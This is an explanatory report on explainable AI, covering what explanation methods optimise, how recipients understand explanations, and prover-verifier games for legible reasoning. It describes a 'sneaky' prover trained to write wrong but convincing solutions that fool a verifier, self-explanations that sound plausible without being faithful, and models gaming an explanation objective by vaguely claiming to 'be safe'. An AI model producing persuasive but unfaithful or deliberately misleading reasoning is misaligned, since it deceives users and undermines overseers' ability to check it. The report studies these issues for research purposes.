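# What AI systems optimise their explanations for, and what different people understand from them

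## What does it take for an explanation to be understood?

An explanation answers a question, usually one that begins with "why". Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests ways for AI systems to give such answers. The field arose because deep neural networks and similar models turn an input into an output through millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers. Researchers therefore wrote methods that produce explanations. Each method optimises an objective, which is a quantity its designers chose in advance, such as closeness to the model's behaviour or the approval of human raters. The people who are supposed to benefit from the explanations are the recipients. Together they make up the audience, whose members differ in knowledge and purpose.

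Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model trained on past borrowers' repayment records. The model gives one application a low score, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant wants to know what to change before trying again, or whether there are grounds for a complaint. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score or override it. The developer who maintains the model suspects a bug, and the regulator wants to know whether the bank treats groups of applicants lawfully. All four might ask the same question, "Why did the model score this application so low?"

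Heise online's *ECJ* reported that an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company behind such a check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, the company can keep the algorithm from the customer, but an authority or a court may still see protected material and weigh the interests involved. European law therefore already gives different recipients different information, but it leaves open what the woman should be able to do once she has the description.

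### What AI systems explain, and in what form

Some explanations concern a model's own behaviour, such as why it gave an application a particular score. Others concern the world, as when a language model (a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text) explains how compound interest works. The applicant may well need both. Checking an explanation of the score means comparing it with what the model did, while checking an account of compound interest means comparing it with the facts of finance. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless treats the two as one activity with one goal. Its main examples are a loop in a computer program and the English present progressive.

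Explanations of a model's behaviour take several forms, three of which recur in this report. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a weight that shows how much it influenced the output. For the loan, it might be a bar chart with a long bar for missed payments and a short one for age. LIME, a well-known attribution method, repeatedly makes small changes to the input and records how the decision shifts, without examining the model's internal computation.

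A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, for example that the bank would have approved the application if the applicant had owed 4,000 euros less. It is easy to confuse with a contrastive explanation, which uses facts about the application as it stands to explain why the bank refused it rather than approved it.

A self-explanation is a language model's account, in words, of its own answer. If the bank had a language model read the file and the loan officer asked it to explain its answer, it might write that the applicant's income looked unstable. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects what the model did, and a self-explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Some researchers have accepted this openly and offered generated texts as rationalisations, like the reasons people make up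 when pressed about their own behaviour.

### A text, or an exchange between two parties

The chart and the sentence are products that one can print, score and send to a thousand applicants. But "explanation" also means something two parties do together, and much of what makes an explanation work happens in that exchange.

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He separates the product from two processes: the mental work of finding the causes and choosing among them, and the social work of passing that knowledge on. He also draws four findings from the literature that he thinks AI researchers had mostly missed:

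- People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why P happened instead of Q, even when they mention only P. An applicant whose colleague got a loan on the same salary is asking about the difference between the two files.
- People select. Almost nobody expects the complete cause of an event, and explainers pick one or two causes out of very many, with some bias in the picking.
- Statistics satisfy people less than causes do. "Applicants from your postcode default more often" leaves the question standing unless someone adds why they do.
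- Explaining is social. The explainer chooses what to say in light of what they believe the other person already believes.

These findings are about people explaining things to other people. Miller applies them to machines partly by arguing that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and will expect the same sort of explanation from them. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that any given loan applicant will treat a scoring model this way. Harder to dismiss is his complaint about the field, which he and his co-authors called "the inmates running the asylum", that the people who build models are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson because they know the models best.

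Richard Feynman demonstrated the social side of explanation when a BBC interviewer asked him why magnets repel each other. According to *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020), he replied that a proper answer depended on what the interviewer already knew, and that any answer could set off a new round of questions. Atakishiyev and colleagues conclude that a single explanation may be quite insufficient for several recipients. Their example is saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels with the most influence on a classification. A developer can use one for debugging, but a layperson who wants to know why the program mislabelled a photograph learns little from it.

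### Understanding as something a person can do

If the product alone doesn't settle whether an explanation worked, the answer must also depend on the recipient. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argues, for three reasons, that the field should aim for understanding instead of explanations as such.

The first concerns truth. Philosophers of science traditionally require every statement in an explanation to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can meet that standard for an opaque model, because nobody can trace a decision to particular causal paths inside it. He argues this partly on the grounds that training involves randomness, which seems weak, since a finished credit model will usually return the same score for the same form. The number of interdependent values is a better argument. Understanding is compatible with some falsehood. A subway map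 distorts distances and moves tunnels, but people can find their way with it because it shows the lines, stations and interchanges correctly.

His second reason concerns the audience. Physics students are expected to become physicists and master the best explanations in their field, but no one expects a parole officer or a loan officer to become a computer scientist. The third concerns trust. Researchers often justify explanations by saying that they produce trust, but to trust a decision is to act on it, and whether people act also depends on their interests, their resources and how much risk they can bear. Two loan officers who understand a model equally well can reasonably disagree about whether to follow it.

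For Páez, understanding is above all the capacity to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who has heard on television that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is warming, but can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to the temperature. In *Axe the X in XAI* (2024), Páez proposes the label "understandable AI" and gives a more practical criterion, which is whether people can use a system successfully and draw correct inferences from it.

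*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) turns the same idea into a list of abilities: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening, explaining and designing. The paper's example is a system that ranks job applicants, which can be adapted to the loan with few changes. The loan officer must at least recognise that 310 is a low score. The applicant needs to assess whether a protected attribute such as ethnicity played a part, or to intervene by changing the application. The regulator has to predict whether the model will keep meeting a fairness standard, and the developer must be able to alter the model if it doesn't. The later abilities tend to be harder, though the order isn't strict. A developer could explain every step of a score without knowing enough about lending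 to tell whether the score was sensible.

*In Terms of Explainability*, a 2026 paper on requirements for self-explaining systems, defines understanding this way. It counts a person as understanding something if they have "one or several" of the relevant abilities. Taken literally, that is very generous, since a loan officer would qualify just by being able to read the number off the screen. The definition is useful only when someone also names the ability that matters for the particular recipient. From here on, understanding means what a recipient can do after an explanation that they could not do before.

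Someone can repeat an explanation without understanding it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares this to a student who memorises a textbook and passes the exam, but then fails on a related problem. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) explicitly rules out the feeling of having understood as sufficient, and suggests a harder test for engineers, which is whether they can find and fix the bug. People often rate their own understanding (their "perceived understanding") higher than their results on such tests justify.

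Satisfaction, trust and agreement are each different from understanding. An applicant may be content with a friendly letter from the bank but unable to say what would have changed the outcome. Some experiments have found that giving an explanation raises trust, whatever the explanation's quality. And an applicant who understands that the model penalised their postcode will probably trust the bank less and disagree with the refusal more. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, lists contesting a decision among the purposes of understanding, so by that measure an explanation can succeed even if it leaves the applicant angry.

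### Correct answers and good answers

An older dispute in philosophy about what a good explanation is lies behind this. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (Kim, 2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, on which an explanation is the correct answer to a why-question, from pragmatic theories, on which it is a good answer for an explainer to give to a particular audience. Most of the classic accounts covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, which define explanation in terms of laws, statistics or causal mechanisms, are non-pragmatic, while Bas van Fraassen's analysis of why-questions is pragmatic.

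Kim imagines a kindergartner who asks a researcher about his brother's Down's syndrome and is given a scientific paper in reply. The non-pragmatic theorist says that the paper explains the condition and the boy has failed to understand it. This view has some merit. The causes of the condition don't change with the reader, and Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, compares the study of how scientists communicate to an astronomer's study of atmospheric distortion, which helps one see the stars but isn't about them.

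Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) formalise the pragmatic side in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she answers, "I was just in Rome!" Bob knows that a tan comes either from being in Rome while the sun shines or from something else, such as a tanning salon. With three yes-or-no facts (Rome, sun, salon), five combinations fit the tan he sees. Harding and colleagues take "because I was in Rome" to be true only where Rome was an actual cause of the tan. That leaves two of the five, and the sun shines in both. So Bob learns that it was sunny in Rome, which Alice never mentioned. If he already knows that it rained there all week, only two combinations fit the tan, and her answer is false in both, so the same words explain nothing to him.

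Without its causal requirement, this account would count anything that makes a fact less surprising as an explanation. The fact that a man takes birth control pills could then explain, to a sufficiently ignorant listener, why he isn't pregnant. Kim raises a related worry about deception. If a good explanation is one that serves its audience's goals, and the goal is for oncologists to trust a diagnostic program, then hypnotising them would seem to qualify. A bank could likewise tell every refused applicant that their income was too low, whether or not it was true. The message is short and believable, and an applicant who mainly wanted the matter closed might be better off.

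Kim responds by keeping the audience in the definition and adding conditions. The recipient must be able to answer relevant what-if questions, the content must be reasonably accurate, and the right answers must not come from luck. He applies these conditions to a refused mortgage. The bank sends its model ten fake applications with equal qualifications, five from white applicants and five from black applicants. The model accepts all five white applicants and two of the black ones, and the bank discovers that the model had linked African American names to poor postcodes. An applicant who understands this can say how a whiter-sounding name would have changed their chances. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so the examiner has to vary the question. The invented story about low income fails the accuracy condition, even if the applicant is happy with it.

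On this view, correctness is necessary but not sufficient. The rest of the argument depends on this position, though not everyone holds it. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), a system for giving feedback to students, describes the whole dispute as one over whether radically false statements can be part of an explanation, with pragmatists saying they can. But Kim is a pragmatist who says they can't, and Peter Achinstein, who developed an early pragmatic theory, also required a correct answer, according to *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021). It is less clear how inaccurate an explanation can be and still produce understanding, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems, reports no consensus on this for AI explanations.

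### Where explanations fail

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions for an explanation to be both correct and usable. The model must make an accurate prediction, the explainer (the method that generates the explanation) must be faithful and address the user's needs, and the user must understand the explanation and use it properly.

They sort the failures into two classes. System-specific failures include misleading explanations, where the model's prediction is wrong or the explanation misrepresents how the model reached it. The bank's chart may show missed payments as the reason for a score that was actually based on the postcode. Explanations can also contradict each other. Of two methods, each faithful by its own definition, one can rank the applicant's debts first and the other fourth, and two nearly identical applications can get quite different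 charts.

User-specific failures can occur even when the technology works as intended. An explanation may be mismatched, as when the applicant wants to know what to change and gets a list of weights. It may be counterintuitive. For instance, an experienced loan officer may see that a higher income lowered the score and conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the model is broken. Or the recipient may draw a biased inference, for example by considering only the first bar in the chart.

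Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first, partly because developers can do it without recruiting users. That seems sensible, but developers may be tempted to stop there, and these checks can't reveal a mismatch. Their label for the second class is also a little unfortunate. Their example of mismatch is a diagnostic tool that listed the features behind its verdict, when many of the doctors who tried it would have preferred to see alternative hypotheses. The designers had answered a different question, and the doctors had not misread anything. By Bove and colleagues' own account of success, meeting the user's needs was the explainer's job.

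## What does an AI system optimise when it produces an explanation?

An explanation method returns whatever scores best on its objective, whether or not that is what the recipient needed. Usually no term in the objective changes with the recipient, and a constant or another model is often used instead. This is easy to check because most objectives fit on one line.

### Fit to the model, with a limit on length

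LIME is an early example, and its designers did think about the reader. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a prediction as the simple model g that minimises a sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

In the loan case, x is the application, f is the bank's model, and G is a family of models simple enough to show to somebody, in practice weighted sums. L measures how badly g imitates f on applications that resemble x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME's changes to the input consist of blanking out random entries, and L adds up the squared differences between the two models' scores on the altered copies:

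L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ lists the entries kept in it, and the weight πₓ(z) is larger for copies closer to the original.

For text, Ω is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. K is the only part of the formula that reflects the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues write that interpretability depends on the audience, since machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small probabilistic network while laypeople may prefer a few weighted features. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they use one constant for everybody and leave varying it to future work.

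The designers also choose units that people can read, such as words instead of numerical codes, but they do so once, before the optimisation starts. K limits only the length of the explanation, so six features that only the bank's staff know incur the same penalty as six that everyone knows.

Many other attribution methods have the same structure. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular ones all fit a simple model to the real one around the input. They differ only in how they measure the misfit and in the neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs they measure it on. LIME switches features off, vanilla gradients makes vanishingly small changes, and integrated gradients scales the whole input up from zero. The neighbourhood in effect determines which question the explanation answers. A gradient shows how a tiny change in debt would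 affect the applicant's score, and LIME estimates the effect of removing the debt entry from the form. Neither answers an applicant who wants to know how paying off 4,000 euros would change the score.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) does take the recipient's knowledge into account, although its framework evaluates explanations and doesn't produce them. The framework represents what the user already knows as a set of functions that the model might be, and evaluates an explanation by how much the user learns about the model from it. Common attribution methods are uninformative if the user can assume little or nothing about the model, but become informative once the user can assume that it is simple or robust. So a developer with good reason to believe that the credit model is smooth could learn something about it from a chart that is uninformative to the applicant.

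### Many raters, one reward

Language models usually learn to write explanations people like through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works the same way for a self-explanation as for a lesson on compound interest. In the standard version, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets it out, human evaluators compare two outputs y₁ and y₂ for the same prompt x, and a reward model r learns to predict their choices:

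P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability. Further training pushes the language model towards outputs with a high reward r. The formula contains a prompt and two outputs, but no symbol for the person who compared them.

Suppose sixty loan applicants and forty loan officers compare a short and a detailed explanation of a refused loan. The applicants always pick the short one, and the officers always pick the detailed one. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all hundred people had the same slight preference and each picked the short one 60% of the time. A system that maximises r will therefore write the short version for everyone, including the loan officers.

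*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring such differences can bias the reward and lead to a system that fits its target population poorly. One refinement it covers gives each rater a number for how closely their choices follow the shared reward. That wouldn't help here, because the officers consistently choose against the shared ordering and the refined model would treat them as careless raters. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most RLHF methods treat disagreement as noise, although real users' aims may conflict. Some methods learn different rewards for different people, but they depart from the standard objective.

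In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) build a reward specifically for explanations. The explanations state why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither; they don't describe the model's own behaviour. Each case comes with five candidate explanations, ranging from "gold" to "nonsense". A scoring model learns to rank them, and its score becomes the reward.

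The method ranks candidate explanations because ordinary regression gave them scores that were too close together to guide training. In an example about a man playing guitar on stage, regression scored the gold explanation 0.51 and a remark about penguin migration 0.48. Ranking gave them 0.91 and 0.13. Training converged in 1,000 steps with the ranking reward but never converged with the regression reward.

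That solves an engineering problem, but it is unclear whose approval the score represents. Human annotators wrote only the gold explanations, and Bailleux and colleagues call them "the appropriate reference audience for the gold tier". Templates supplied the other four levels, and the designers fixed their order in advance, so nobody checked whether readers find a "good" explanation more helpful than a "fair" one. Several of the scoring models reproduced the intended order perfectly, but this may only mean that templates are easy to recognise.

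### A second model as the listener

Other objectives drop the human rater and reward an explanation for its effect on another model. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, train a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to predict which of two generated images people will prefer. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A second model, the listener, whose parameters stay fixed, reads the reasoning without the final answer and assigns a probability p to the correct image. The reward is

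r = format + 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5)

Format and accuracy are each scored 0 or 1. A correct, well-formatted answer receives a total reward of 1.5 if its reasoning leaves the listener undecided and 1.7 if the listener becomes 90% confident in the right image. The listener's term can add at most 0.25, half of what accuracy adds. This term does not depend on the first model's final answer, so reasoning that points to the right image raises the reward even if the model then names the wrong one.

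On newer images for which human votes were fairly clear, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. The share of answers that contradicted their own reasoning fell only from 10.1% to 8.3%. When Gambashidze and colleagues replaced the reasoning with the fixed sentence "I have finished thinking," the ordinary model did just as well (73%), but the listener-trained model dropped to 70%. So the listener reward seems to have made the answers depend more on the written reasons, which is part of what faithfulness requires. These results don't show whether the reasons help a person, because the listener was a model of the same kind, apparently the one that training began from. A related objective rewards solutions that a weaker model can check.

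Natural language autoencoders, which the AI company Anthropic published in May 2026, explain a model's internal states. An activation h is the list of numbers that a model holds at some layer while it processes a text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns h into a description z, and a shortened copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover h from z alone. The verbalizer's reward is the negative squared error of that recovery:

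r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that nothing in this objective requires z to be readable, or even related in meaning to h. The descriptions are in English because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that starting point.

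Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation. A shelf mark similarly identifies a library book without describing its contents. The method does produce false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the passage never mentions.

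Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found evidence that the descriptions have some causal connection to what the model does. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description of the model's state as it wrote a rhyme, converted the edit back into a change in activation, and got the model to abandon "rabbit" about half the time. Establishing this connection took a separate experiment because a high reward would not have demonstrated it.

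### Predicting what the model will do

A simulatability objective rewards an explanation if someone can use it to predict the model's behaviour. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train language models this way on their self-explanations. The model answers a general question about how it behaves, which gives an explanation e, and separately responds to a concrete request, which gives a behaviour y. It produces each without seeing the other. A function φ scores how well e predicts y, and training minimises

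loss = −E[φ(e, y)]

where E is the average over sampled pairs. All the assumptions about the recipient are inside φ. In one experiment the model had learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and had to state the biases. There φ was the log-likelihood that a stated bias assigned to the model's own flips, so the recipient was a scoring program. On ten coins that the researchers had kept out of this training, the fit between stated and actual biases (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

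In the other experiment the model described how it handles a category of requests, such as those that elicit hate speech. A jury of language models, each working from a different moral philosophy, judged whether the model's responses complied with the stated rule, and φ was the average verdict. Pres and colleagues then tested the rules on an outsider, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. They reported

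gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If Gemini was right 60% of the time without the rule and 90% of the time with it, the gain would be 0.75. Before training, the gain was −0.09, so the model's account of itself made Gemini slightly worse at predicting the model. After training, the gain was 0.81.

Of the objectives here, this one comes closest to rewarding understanding, because it measures what the recipient can do with the explanation. But the recipient is again a program or a language model, and whether people gain as much is an empirical question. The jury is only a little like a mixed audience, because its members differ in ethics but not in what they know about the model, and averaging removes even the difference in ethics.

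A model can also satisfy the objective without giving a useful explanation. Models often drifted towards reporting that they follow the principle "be safe" in every situation. That may be accurate by the model's own idea of safety, but nobody could use it to predict a refusal. A model that claims to refuse everything, and does, would also be perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues countered this with more structured questions, extra reward terms and the jury.

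Training can also improve consistency by changing a model's behaviour to match its explanations. When Pres and colleagues did this, the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test fell from 15% to 0.5%. The model's self-explanations still didn't help Gemini, the outside predictor, whose gain from them was −0.29.

### Equal scores, different explanations

Even if everyone agreed on an objective, more than one explanation might satisfy it. Practitioners mostly encounter this problem when explanation methods disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

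The researchers then ran six attribution methods on several data sets, including records of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each. The methods disagreed more on the loan data than on criminal-risk data with seven features. In a follow-up survey, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to choose. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

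*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so they should be expected to disagree. A disagreement reveals instability only if the methods share the same settings, including the baseline (the reference input against which a method measures influence) and the way they alter inputs. A developer can check those settings, but an applicant who receives two charts labelled "importance" cannot tell that they measure different quantities.

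The conflict can't be settled by finding one method that is right everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that, unless the model being explained is itself simple, a simple explanation that fits it well in one neighbourhood will have a worst error in some other neighbourhood at least as large as the worst error of the best simple model.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, makes a similar argument about populations. Li treats the explanation as a predictor in its own right, compares it with the true model, and assumes the following:

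- The loss, which measures prediction error, has an upper limit B.
- On the original population, the average losses of the two differ by at most ε₀.
- In some region A, the explanation's loss is higher than the true model's by at least δ on average.

Suppose a share λ of the population consists of extra cases drawn from A. The explanation's excess loss is at least −ε₀ in the rest of the population and at least δ in the extra share, so overall it is at least λδ − ε₀. For example, suppose an explanation of credit scores works well except for applicants with short credit histories, where δ is 0.4, and ε₀ is 0.02. If the bank opens a branch in a university town and extra applicants of this kind make up 30% of its business, the excess loss is at least 0.10.

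The algebra is sound, but the result depends mostly on the third assumption. A simplification must be wrong for some inputs, but possibly only for inputs that no real applicant would have. Li also says that the shift leaves the true model unaffected, but the theorem only guarantees that that model's loss changes by at most λB, which can exceed the harm to the explanation. Li uses "faithful" to mean true to the patterns in the data, not to a particular model, although the same derivation works with the bank's model in place of the true one.

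Li's remedy is to generate a set of explanations and combine them. An explanation belongs in the set if it is close to the truth and helps a predictive model perform well. Li explicitly distinguishes helping a model from whether people find the explanation useful.

Looking inside the network may not settle the matter. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm that a network actually runs, but its usual criteria can accept many different explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and enumerating the candidate explanations. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and each had on average about 536 consistent readings as a set of logic gates. They also started from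 two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network that passed a strict causal test, including at least one for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training on several tasks at once lowered the number. These are toy networks, far from a language model, but a larger network trained on handwritten digits still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might fade in larger networks, but they think anyone who believes this should show why.

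How much this matters depends on the recipient. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Someone who only wants to predict the output can use either, but a developer who is about to edit a neuron needs to know which one the network uses. When explanations score equally well, the choice between them has to be based on something outside the objective, which may be a default setting, a favourite method or the bank's wish to look good. It could equally be based on the recipient's needs without lowering the score. The objectives assume the following recipients.

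| Objective | What it rewards | Recipient it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A simple model that imitates the real one near an input, using at most K features | Anyone who can read K weighted features |
| Other local attribution methods | The same kind of imitation over a different neighbourhood | Someone whose question happens to match the neighbourhood |
| RLHF reward | Winning comparisons between two outputs | One rater who stands for all of them |
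| Ranking reward | A place near the top of five preset quality levels | The annotators who wrote the top level |
| Listener reward | Correct format, a correct answer, and reasoning that points the listener to the right image | A fixed vision-language model |
| Natural language autoencoder | A text from which a network can rebuild an activation | A shortened copy of the model |
| Self-CTRL, coins | A stated bias that makes the model's own flips likely | A scoring program |
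| Self-CTRL, rules | A stated rule that the model's responses comply with | A jury of language models, averaged |
| Circuit search | A part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole | Nobody in particular |

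## What happens to clarity when a model is trained only to be right or to convince?

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing in the training keeps that reasoning readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects readers. They used primary-school arithmetic, so the explanations here show why an answer is right, not how the model found it.

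Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI took a large model from the GPT-4 family that had already learned from human-written mathematics and rewarded it whenever its final answer was correct. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when they ended in the right answer.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The solutions came from several stages of training. Contractors judged those from before the training reliably, but they were slower with the later ones and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model itself couldn't solve reliably, where a reader's check is most useful.

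### A game against a smaller model

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the large model, the prover, against a weaker one, the verifier. The prover writes a solution z to a problem x, and the verifier gives it a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. Solutions count as checkable if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: on every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier scores it 1.
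- Soundness: whenever any prover of the same kind writes an incorrect solution, the verifier scores it 0.

Neither condition is very useful alone, because a verifier can meet the first by accepting everything, as long as the prover is right, and the second by rejecting everything.

The verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The two models are then trained together in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover is then trained in two roles, and in both it is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the helpful role those solutions must be correct, and in the sneaky role they must be incorrect. The next verifier also learns from the sneaky solutions, so tricks that worked in earlier rounds tend to stop working.

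In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution sets out every step correctly but multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. Two rounds later, the sneaky solution's arithmetic is all correct, but it makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya and so gives her father's age as 75.

Kirchner and colleagues also prove why such a game should work. If the verifier commits to its scores first and the prover then responds as well as it can in both roles, the result is an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. If some wrong solution still scored above zero, for example, the sneaky prover could switch to it and earn more. The proof assumes the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. No real model is that flexible, so in practice they looked for high pass rates and few false acceptances.

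The contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover now solved far more problems. The game therefore preserved the model's original legibility but did not improve it.

### Which readers, and how much time

In the main experiment, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. They had no scratch paper or calculator, and their instructions warned that they might not have time to read everything. When time is limited, a long solution is hard to judge partly because it is long. More time might have helped with the moderately wordy solutions, though probably not with the unintelligible ones. Kirchner and colleagues also excluded four contractors whose performance they couldn't distinguish from guessing. Excluding them is reasonable if they weren't paying attention, but the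 same rule would also remove anyone who found the solutions too hard.

A larger difficulty is that these readers were weaker than the model because of the time limit rather than a lack of knowledge, since most adults can do primary-school arithmetic. A loan officer checking a model's analysis of a company's accounts may not know the accounting, and clear steps won't necessarily teach it. Understanding also takes other abilities besides judging correctness.

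The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is weaker because it comes from a pilot with only ten contractors. They had a minute per solution and saw the training rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Their accuracy on misleading solutions fell as the models' training went on. In the same pilot, Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. The verifier became harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly.

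The size of the verifier matters too. When the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeatedly mentioned "useful concepts" before concluding that somebody had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings.

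The researchers were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people at all. They varied the verifier's size but did not compare readers of different ability, so their results don't show which verifier would suit a beginner and which would suit an expert.

### The legibility tax

The accuracy that a model gives up for clarity is called the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that training with the prover-verifier game raised accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues thought the tax might be avoidable, because their model had used the same text to find the answer and to present it. They suggested that a second model could rewrite the first one's working.

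Kim and Lee built a system of this kind, in which a solver learns only to be correct and a translator then turns its working into a solution that a small verifier can check, keeping the solver's final answer. On 1,024 test problems, adding the translator barely reduced accuracy, from 57.0% to 56.9%. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%, but this comparison may favour the new system. The prover in the original game had no room to reason before starting its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its poor result.

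The paper includes no experiments with people and leaves them to future work. It reports that the translations became shorter and more structured, based on sample outputs. It counts a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8% of the time. But a matching answer doesn't show that the translation is faithful to what the solver did, since the translator can reach the same answer through steps the solver never took.

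The solver was also wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator presents those answers too. The translator's reward does little to protect readers from these errors. When the solver's answer is wrong, the translator loses 2 points if the verifier scores its translation below average, but almost nothing if the score is slightly above average. A human experiment would have to test whether readers would notice the errors in such translations.

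### Reasoning that helps a model and reasoning that people can follow

Developers also use written reasoning as training material for smaller models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the reasoning traces that work best for this purpose are also the ones people find clearest. Their questions were about overlapping dates, such as which other employer a man had while he worked at a certain university. They trained four small language models on correct answers paired with one of several kinds of trace:

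- the long traces that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words
- explanations of them that another model wrote afterwards
- short traces that a program assembled by naming the type of overlap and the relevant fact

R1's own traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The assembled traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

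In the human study, 100 people recruited online each read five examples of one kind of trace and rated them from 1 to 5. R1's traces scored 3.46 for whether participants had understood the reasoning, and the assembled traces scored 4.56. R1's traces scored 4.65 for mental demand, and the assembled traces scored 2.31. The traces that people found easiest to follow were therefore poor training material, at least for this task.

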